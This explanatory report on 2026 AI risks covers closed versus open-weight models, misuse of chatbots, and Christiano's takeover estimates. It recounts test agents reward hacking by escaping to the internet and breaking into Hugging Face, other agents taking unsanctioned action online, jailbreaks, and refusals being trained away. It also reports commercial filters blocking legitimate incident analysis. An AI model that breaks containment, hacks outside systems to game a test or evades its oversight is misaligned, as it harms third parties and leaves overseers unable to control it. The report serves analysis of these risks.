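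Showing that models know a lot of biology is easier than showing that they make novices dangerous. The best direct evidence on whether they do is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the group with language models completed the core tasks (roughly four people), compared with about 7% of the internet-only group (roughly five).

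This suggests that hands-on skill is a barrier, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the people with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and it can't show how much today's models would help a trained biologist, who already has the hands-on skill.

### Harm from mass use

A chatbot can harm people who rely on it even if it isn't especially capable. Language models produce false statements fluently because they learn to write probable text, and a falsehood can be as probable as the truth. ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025. If, hypothetically, one answer in a thousand contained a serious mistake, users would receive 18 million such answers a week.

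Some users also grow dependent on a chatbot or find that it agrees with their delusions. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For 700 million users, that is about 490,000 people in the first group and just over a million in each of the others.

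These numbers are rough because software that looks for rare conditions flags many people who don't have them, as welfare fraud models do. The estimates also don't show what ChatGPT caused, since people already in crisis may turn to a chatbot as they would to a friend.

Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

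The allegations are unproven. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT told a particular person, but not how often it gives such responses or whether the person would have been safer without it. OpenAI is in the best position to find out, because it has everyone's logs and can compare conversations before and after it changes a model.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

When many organisations rent the same few models, they make the same mistakes. Suppose an applicant sends a CV to ten employers, and each uses a different screening method that rejects half the applicants. If the methods are independent, the chance of ten rejections is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If all ten use one chatbot with the same prompt, the chance could be as high as 50%, and no single employer would notice anything wrong.

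A supplier's interruptions also affect its customers, as when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A large bank can sign contracts with two suppliers and switch between them, but it then has to test everything twice.

The few companies that develop the most capable closed models are also very valuable targets for theft, and a model is no longer closed once its file is stolen. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, said in November that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that these actors had enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms.

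### What closed access lets a developer do

The developer of a closed model can intervene at several points, starting with screening customers before they make any requests. Anthropic restricts Mythos to approved organisations, and OpenAI's "trusted access" programme gives vetted security teams more help with hacking tasks than other customers get.

Automated filters can block a request or pass it to a weaker model, as Anthropic's do in Fable. The developer can also keep records and look for patterns that no single request reveals, such as fifty accounts working on pieces of the same attack. If it finds one, it can ban the accounts and report them to the police.

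Patching is probably the most underrated of these controls. When a developer finds a hole in its safeguards, it can fix the service for every customer at once or withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

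All of these powers depend on the developer holding the only copy of the weights, and most disappear once it publishes the weights. They also depend on the developer noticing the problem and being willing to act, even if it loses customers.

### Misuse of closed services

Developers' own reports show that determined users get past safeguards. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how hackers used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It believed the Chinese state sponsored them. Claude did most of the work, and the hackers stepped in at a few key decisions. They broke into a small number of the targets. Anthropic detected the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the organisations, but only after some of the damage was done. Claude's exaggerated and sometimes invented findings also hampered the hackers.

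Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a different kind of misuse. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Kimi's maker Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. Customers are also hard to screen when they can open new accounts under other names.

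A model's refusal doesn't necessarily stop a harmful project. OpenAI's February 2026 report on malicious uses of its models describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

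Reports like these contain names, dates and methods, but they can't show how common misuse is, because developers describe only what they caught and choose which cases to publish.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known failure of 2026 happened during OpenAI's own testing and involved no malicious user. In July, the company tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure their full ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents got onto the internet, inferred that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke into its systems to get them.

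OpenAI's later technical report gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to odd activity by agents in the test; they advise that stopping it isn't necessary |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
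| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI had complete access to the models and their records, and two warnings before the break-in, but Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. By then the agents had obtained credentials and limited internal data, and had downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected, but concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

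Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as its designers intended. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in messages to each other were among those 198. OpenAI also found that the models had earned rewards for similar cheating during training, which reinforced the behavior.

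This is better evidence about risks inside a laboratory than about risks to ordinary customers. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. But a developer has to test its models without safeguards at some point, and it understands its newest models least.

Other companies' safeguards hindered Hugging Face's defence. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, and first tried leading models through commercial services. The services blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands, because their filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.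 Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an attack, but says this isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. At the time, the company suspected that the attack came from either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. It was later found to have come from an experiment run by a developer of closed models.

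OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. This should work for a well-known company with a security team, but a school or small manufacturer is unlikely to apply for approval before something goes wrong, and would then need help within hours.

### Other escapes and the September pause

There were other cases besides Hugging Face. Between 25 and 28 July, while testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the worst one, which Willison quotes from AISI's paper, Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of a real project as part of an attempted attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)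 reports that a second tester found similar cases. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its environment, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

It isn't clear whether newer models behave better. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true, since a model may break fewer rules overall but break one important rule more often. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended it to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

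On 20 September, OpenAI's monitors caught another research model that had gained limited internet access, this time because of a configuration error. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. In October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training.

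OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out new safety arrangements for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, monitors follow everything frontier models do, and if a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If the control system goes down, the output of frontier research models also stops.

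OpenAI responded much better in September than in July. Its own monitors found the problem, and it gave up eleven days of work on its most valuable models. It also says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI doesn't claim that its isolated environments can't be breached, and outsiders mostly have to rely on its account of how well they work. California's attorney general has sued the company over what he says were at least 80 escapes from testing environments, and wants a court to order safeguards.

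### How likely is a takeover?

Some researchers think incidents like these could lead to an AI takeover. Christiano, who pioneered training models on human feedback, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

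A week later he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year unless the industry slows down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives a three-year risk near 50% if the laboratories take no proactive steps. A steady 10% a year would produce only 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³), so he must expect the risk to grow or think the laboratories' precautions matter a great deal.

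Part of his case is that training rewards models for high scores, which isn't the same as rewarding them for helping people, and he worries that models are learning to game the grading (Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the lectures). The agents in the ExploitGym test did that. He thinks better grading should help for a few more generations of models, but Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises him as giving no single current method more than a 50% chance of controlling superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while speeding up AI research.

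Christiano also worries that a rival country could steal the best models or methods. A laboratory that saw its own systems going wrong then couldn't safely slow down, because the rival would carry on. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He was speaking as a private citizen and admits that few people share his view.

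*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects this picture. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades because people first had to build products, reorganise their work and learn what was safe. They argue that even a highly capable system has little power unless people give it access and authority, which organisations do slowly where mistakes would be serious. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. They expect familiar methods such as audits, limited permissions and fail-safes to keep people in charge, and would put more effort into helping society withstand failures than into restricting the technology.

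The Hugging Face incident poses a problem for their argument. The agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers even though nobody had given it to them. This happened inside a laboratory, before the stronger model had become a product, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. Christiano worries largely about what happens at that stage.

But the incident doesn't fit a takeover story very well either. The agents were trying to get test answers, and two companies shut them out within days. Several of OpenAI's failures were ordinary ones that organisations have long experience of fixing, such as staff seeing a warning and letting the test continue. Christiano also points to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an AI system can produce a proof without anyone's permission but would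 need permission to run a power grid.

Christiano's percentages are one expert's judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Confidence that ordinary controls will hold is also a judgement, and the containment failures of 2026 count against it. OpenAI now has teams of its own models try to escape from their test environments. A long run of failed attempts would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but only if OpenAI also published any successful escapes.

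## What changes when a model's weights are published?

OpenAI could pause its most capable models in September because it held every copy of them. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because whoever downloads them decides how the model runs, and the developer can't get them back.

The Chinese company Z.AI published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. On 14 August, it announced that it would hold them back for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI also acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after the release. The weights were due out on 28 August, according to Semafor's *Anticipated release of China's Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026). By 6 September,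 *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, showed 410,074 downloads in the past month and listed 37 compressed versions, which need less memory. Automated software probably made many of those downloads, but Z.AI cannot retrieve any of the copies.

### Who holds each control

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model from use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same faults, OpenAI could have published a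 better version, but people who preferred the faulty one or never heard about the problem would have kept using it.

| Control | Closed model | Model running on someone else's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can log every request | Only the person running it can keep logs |
| Filtering | The developer can block requests and answers | Works if the person running it leaves the filter on |
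| Banning | The developer can close accounts | There are no accounts to close; a licence can forbid some uses |
| Patching | One fix reaches every customer | Each user decides whether to install the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can stop the service | Existing copies keep working |
| Content labelling | The service can mark everything it produces | Users can switch the marking off or damage it |
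| Trained-in refusals | Part of the model | Still part of the model, until someone trains them away |

Most of these controls are still available after release, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. A hospital can log and filter its staff's requests to GLM-5.3 as strictly as OpenAI does with its customers, but a criminal gang running the same model won't. Hosting companies, which most users of large open-weight models rely on, can also filter requests and close accounts, although a customer they ban can look for a less careful host.

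After publishing a model's weights, the developer can see only part of how the model is used. If it sells access through its own service, as Z.AI does, it can watch for abuse there and use what it finds to guess what people are doing with downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues recommend this and suggest also checking modified versions that people post publicly. Neither method would reveal a group that downloads the model once and works in private.

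Licences are a weak replacement for the ability to ban users. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. Meta could perhaps have sued, but it could not have cut off access.

Governments also lose the power to withdraw a model once its weights are published. According to Fortune (2026), the US government used export controls in June 2026 to block distribution of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards on hacking. A similar order against GLM-5.3 today might stop American companies from hosting it, but would not affect the copies already on private machines.

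Content labelling also fails when weights are published, because the label is added by the software that picks each token, and people who run the model themselves can leave that step out. A service can mark text by secretly dividing the vocabulary in half before it picks each token, then making the model slightly favour one half. Readers don't notice, but a detector that knows the divisions can count the tokens from the favoured halves. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 100 would come from those halves, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7, so a text with 140 is almost certainly marked.

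A developer can train a mark into the weights instead. Casper and colleagues report that common modifications, such as compressing the model or merging it with another, can make current versions of these marks undetectable. So a platform trying to trace fake reviews might find a mark if they came from a closed service but not if they came from a downloaded model.

### Refusals can be trained away

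Trained refusals are the most useful safeguard an open-weight developer has left after publishing a model, because they are part of the weights that people download. They are also fragile, because developers train a model to refuse by adjusting its weights to make a refusal the more probable answer, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again to undo that training.

In July, the US standards agency NIST assessed the previous version, GLM-5.2 (NIST, 2026). It found the model potentially better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting prompts designed to get around its refusals. But it added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well the model resists such prompts.

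Very few people need the skill to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. A professional team can strip a model's refusals and post the result for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Size offers some protection, since running or retraining the largest models takes substantial hardware, and Tse and colleagues think misuse of frontier open-weight models will therefore be concentrated among well-resourced groups.

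Refusals can also weaken by accident. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts and end up with one that drafts better clauses but is also more willing to help with fraud. Researchers have found this effect with harmless, widely used training data. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss it, so the firm may not notice. The effect can also occur in closed models, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and several of the experiments used those services. But the developer still runs the resulting model and can put a filter in front of it.

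### Flaws in a shared base model

People have posted more than 100,000 models built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family to Hugging Face, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Fine-tuning usually changes only a small part of the base model's behavior. If a version of Qwen handled a certain dialect badly or had a weakness that attackers could trigger with an odd string of text, many of the products built on it would probably have the same flaw.

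A flaw in a closed model reaches every product that uses it, but the developer can fix it for all of them in an afternoon. If Alibaba found a flaw in its open-weight model Qwen, it could publish a corrected version but couldn't update the derivatives other people had made. The maker of each derivative would have to notice the new version, fine-tune it and test it again, and many derivatives are abandoned hobby projects. Even if makers replaced 90% of the roughly 100,000 derivatives, 10,000 flawed models would remain.

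Once its weights are published, a model may pass from its developer to someone who compresses it, someone else who fine-tunes it and a company that puts it in an app, possibly in four different countries. Any of them could introduce harmful behaviour, by mistake or deliberately, and Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to establish who is responsible.

### What people gain from the weights

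The same loss of central control also makes open weights useful. The best example of private use is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyze the July break-in, which kept the stolen credentials in-house. People tend to overestimate how much a model's country of origin matters here. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, told Semafor that the question is "who owns and operates" the server. An American firm that runs Qwen on its own servers sends nothing to Alibaba, though flaws in the model itself remain a risk wherever it runs.

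People can run a model offline once its weights are published. A clinic without a dependable internet connection can keep a small model on a laptop, and the model will keep working even if its developer goes bankrupt.

When a model's weights are published, researchers can study its internals. Through a closed service, they normally see only the model's answers. With the weights, they can record what happens inside the network while it produces an answer, change part of it and see whether the answer changes. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 let outside groups do this kind of safety research on a model near the frontier. The developer of a closed model could also give outside researchers this access, but it would choose who received it.

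Commercial developers have little reason to put much effort into a language with few paying customers, but published weights let others adapt a capable model to it. Singapore's national AI programme, which develops models for Southeast Asian languages, built a recent one on Qwen, the Jamestown Foundation reports. The programme could then concentrate on the languages instead of paying to train a model from scratch.

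When a model's weights are published, any hosting company can sell access to the same model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, cost about a sixth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Çelebi (2026), in *Z.ai launches GLM-5.2 open model with strong coding performance*. Openness may not explain the whole difference, since Z.AI could have a cheaper model or be accepting a lower profit. Open weights also help new developers get started. Many Chinese laboratories initially built on Meta's Llama, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts, and some of their models are now more popular than Meta's.

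*Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a co-author of the paper by Casper and colleagues, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. This benefit is harder to measure than a price. It would matter more if AI becomes as powerful as the leading laboratories expect, but the dangers of release would also be greatest then.

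People disagree most about whether publishing weights helps defenders. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He says hospitals can't change tactics as fast as ransomware gangs, which can do so in a week.

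As evidence that its GLM models help defenders, Z.AI says they have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. That work is useful, but Z.AI could have done it without publishing any weights. Publishing them has the narrower benefit of letting a defender act immediately, without a supplier's permission. Papadatos is probably right about the hospital, which may not have anyone who could run GLM-5.2 during an attack, but a security company that protects fifty hospitals might have someone who could.

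### Protections that survive release

Since people can undo training that suppresses a skill, the most promising approach is to keep the model from learning the skill. Developers can do this by filtering dangerous material out of the text before training begins. The best results are in biology, where Casper and colleagues describe research led by O'Brien, their paper's second author. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, and the resulting models withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights.

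Tamper-resistant training, which tries to make a trained model hard to alter, has done worse. Its developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, even the best ones last only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack requiring thousands of training steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the number of steps may not be much of an obstacle. Finding suitable training material might be harder than paying for the computation, but they say nobody knows how much harder.

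Filtering has other limits. O'Brien's filter removed many harmless documents. A model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper, and many models can now search the web for one. OpenAI's researchers found the filtering they tried on gpt-oss ineffective. Filtering also doesn't work well against general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

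Hacking may be the hardest case, because finding a flaw takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to exploit it or to fix it. Z.AI describes GLM-5.3's hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected during the later stages of training. "Emergent" is not quite accurate, since Axios reports that the company specifically had the model practise such tasks. The skill came largely from practice rather than from a set of documents that somebody could have removed from the training data.

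Few developers report using any of these protections. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025:

| Protection | Models whose documentation mentions it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
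| Ways to trace copies and derivatives | 0 |

Four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5, had no mention of any of the five. A developer may do more than it writes down, but it has little incentive to. Robust protection costs money, can make the model worse, and mainly benefits people who aren't customers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) suggests that the US government should promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet performance and safety criteria. That would improve the incentives, but the government would need a safety test that developers can pass with the available methods.

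Z.AI tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. It first let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings, then broadened access, and released the weights last. A researcher at Concordia AI said this was the first time, as far as they knew, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Concordia works with Z.AI, so the researcher isn't a neutral source, but the assessment seems fair.

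The delay gives defenders time to find and fix flaws, and gives the developer a last chance to change its mind. It doesn't make the published model safer unless the developer changes the model. Z.AI had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but people who download the weights can run the model without them.

A developer could publish most of the network and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could run the model without access to those servers. Casper and colleagues consider this a possible step before full release, but constant communication with the servers slows the model down, and researchers don't know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part.

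After release, the sites that distribute models are the main remaining point of control. Hugging Face can remove a model that violates its rules, and could ask who is downloading the most dangerous ones. This is difficult at the site's scale, which Özcan and colleagues put at more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025. Casper and colleagues say that such platforms struggle to identify the models that break their rules. Software can sometimes infer from the weights which base model a file came from, but it works poorly on models made by merging several others. People can also upload a deleted model to another site.

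### The Z.AI and Concordia framework

The framework by Z.AI and Concordia AI is an attempt to decide when a developer should release a frontier model's weights despite these limits. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

- Deployment environment is where and under what rules people will run the model.
- Threat source is who or what could cause harm with it, including human error and the model's own faults.
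- Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

The first three factors come from an earlier framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the laboratory applied to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). These factors determine how much danger a release creates, and the release is unacceptable if that is more than a society's resilience allows it to absorb. For example, a given level of biological skill would be less worrying if DNA suppliers checked their orders for dangerous sequences.

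Tse and colleagues argue that warning levels should be stricter for open-weight models, so that a skill too weak to delay a closed model might delay an open one. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a model for a serious crime, and its help would give each of them a 1% chance of success. A closed service blocks 95% of them:

Closed: 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5 successful crimes

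Open: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 successful crimes

To be as safe as the closed model, the open model could be only one-twentieth as helpful, giving each person a 0.05% chance. The gap would be larger if publication also attracted more criminals. But if the closed service blocked only half of them, the open model could be half as helpful. The case for much stricter levels therefore depends on closed safeguards working well, and Tse and colleagues concede that people have bypassed those too.

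They also want developers to test the most dangerous version someone could make from the weights, not just the published version. GLM-5.3 is a good argument for this. Z.AI says GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, and that all of its gains came from further training. On ExploitGym, the hacking tests that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, GLM-5.2 solved 29 of 869 tasks within two hours and GLM-5.3 solved 105. Few groups could match Z.AI's training, but a test of GLM-5.2 as published would have missed most of the hacking ability that further training could produce from its weights.

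The assessment puts a model in the green, yellow or red zone. A developer can publish a green model in full, but should restrict a yellow one or release it in stages, and should suspend the release of a red one. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the only measures left are those that others, such as hosting sites and defenders, can take.

The four dimensions are sensible questions, but Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining them and call for a "holistic judgment". Resilience is especially hard to apply. They say a model could be acceptable for one society and not for another, but a developer can't publish weights only in well-prepared countries. Applying this idea would mean either judging each release by the least prepared places it could affect, which would be very strict, or deciding that some places don't count.

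Tse and colleagues leave loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction, out of their section on identifying risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. The incidents of 2026 give them some support, since the worst known escape involved closed models inside OpenAI. Loss of control is still covered indirectly, because the red zone relies on limits from another Concordia framework that includes it.

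Still, their own argument about irreversibility applies here. OpenAI can order its own research models to halt, but nobody could give that order to agents running on copies of an open-weight model if they began to misbehave on thousands of private machines. Publishing the weights may not make such behaviour more likely, but it would make it much harder to stop. Evidence of it may also be slow to appear when developers can't see how people use their models.

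### What binds a developer?

Very little in the framework is binding. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.AI, but it makes recommendations to developers in general and doesn't commit Z.AI to following them. It also doesn't name an outside body that could declare a model red and stop its release.

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as a practical example and say that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But Z.AI had announced the length of the delay at the start, before the tests were finished. It may have been confident of the results, or prepared to extend the delay if they were bad. Outsiders can't distinguish either case from one in which the company had already decided to publish whatever the results.

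Governments haven't filled the gap yet. China allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Tech Policy Press concludes from this that officials there did not consider the risk unacceptable. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking ability of some closed models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't yet cover open ones.

A careful developer also can't protect the public by itself. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. This gives companies less reason to hold back, since doing so may lose them customers without keeping the capability out of circulation for long. Z.AI could at least make its promises easier to check by stating, before it trains its next model, which test results would lead it to withhold the weights.

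## How much extra risk does publishing weights add?

When Z.AI published GLM-5.3, criminals could already download other models, get around the safeguards on closed ones or use hacking tools without AI, so they would have committed some of their crimes without GLM-5.3. A fair judgement of the release depends on its marginal risk, which is how much more harm people do with the published model than they would have done without it.

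### Estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Work out the existing risk, meaning the harm those people can do without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk that remains.
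5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up their passwords, is a convenient threat to try this on. Take some invented figures. A gang sends hospital staff 10,000 emails a month that pretend to come from the IT department. The hospital's spam filter stops 95% of them, and 4% of the people who get the other 500 type in their password. But most staff also need a code from their phone to log in, which keeps the gang out of 80% of those accounts. Now suppose a downloaded model writes more convincing emails, which fool 8% of readers:

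Without AI: 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.2 = 4 accounts a month

With the open-weight model: 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.08 × 0.2 = 8 accounts a month

The marginal risk is 4 accounts a month. But perhaps the gang could already get a closed chatbot to write the emails by claiming they were for staff training, and those emails would fool 7% of readers:

With the closed chatbot: 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.07 × 0.2 = 7 accounts a month

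The open-weight model adds only 1 account a month compared with that baseline. A developer that wants to publish will prefer this baseline, and a critic will prefer the one without AI.

Defences can also change the result. If the hospital made everyone use a phone code, and this kept the gang out of 95% of accounts instead of 80%, the gang would get into 2 accounts a month with the open-weight model, fewer than before it had any AI. All of this assumes the gang sends the same number of emails. If the model saved so much work that the gang sent ten times as many, it would get into 80 accounts under the original defences, so saving work may well matter more for phishing than writing better emails.

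Figures for this extra risk are hard to find. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. Their framework is most useful for finding what an argument has left out. For example, showing that a model can write a phishing email covers the threat but none of the framework's later steps.

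Descriptions of the threat are often vague. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should describe the attacker before they test a model. The description covers the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details matter because a model might help three people with a rented workshop a lot, even if it adds nothing for a government weapons laboratory.

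### Is a closed model an equal alternative?

The choice between the two phishing baselines depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given by the safety group SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. But Far.ai, another group, found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks" (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

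*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, GLM-5.3's developer, and had an interest in this result. Hackers got Claude to attack about thirty organisations in 2025, so its safeguards do sometimes fail in practice.

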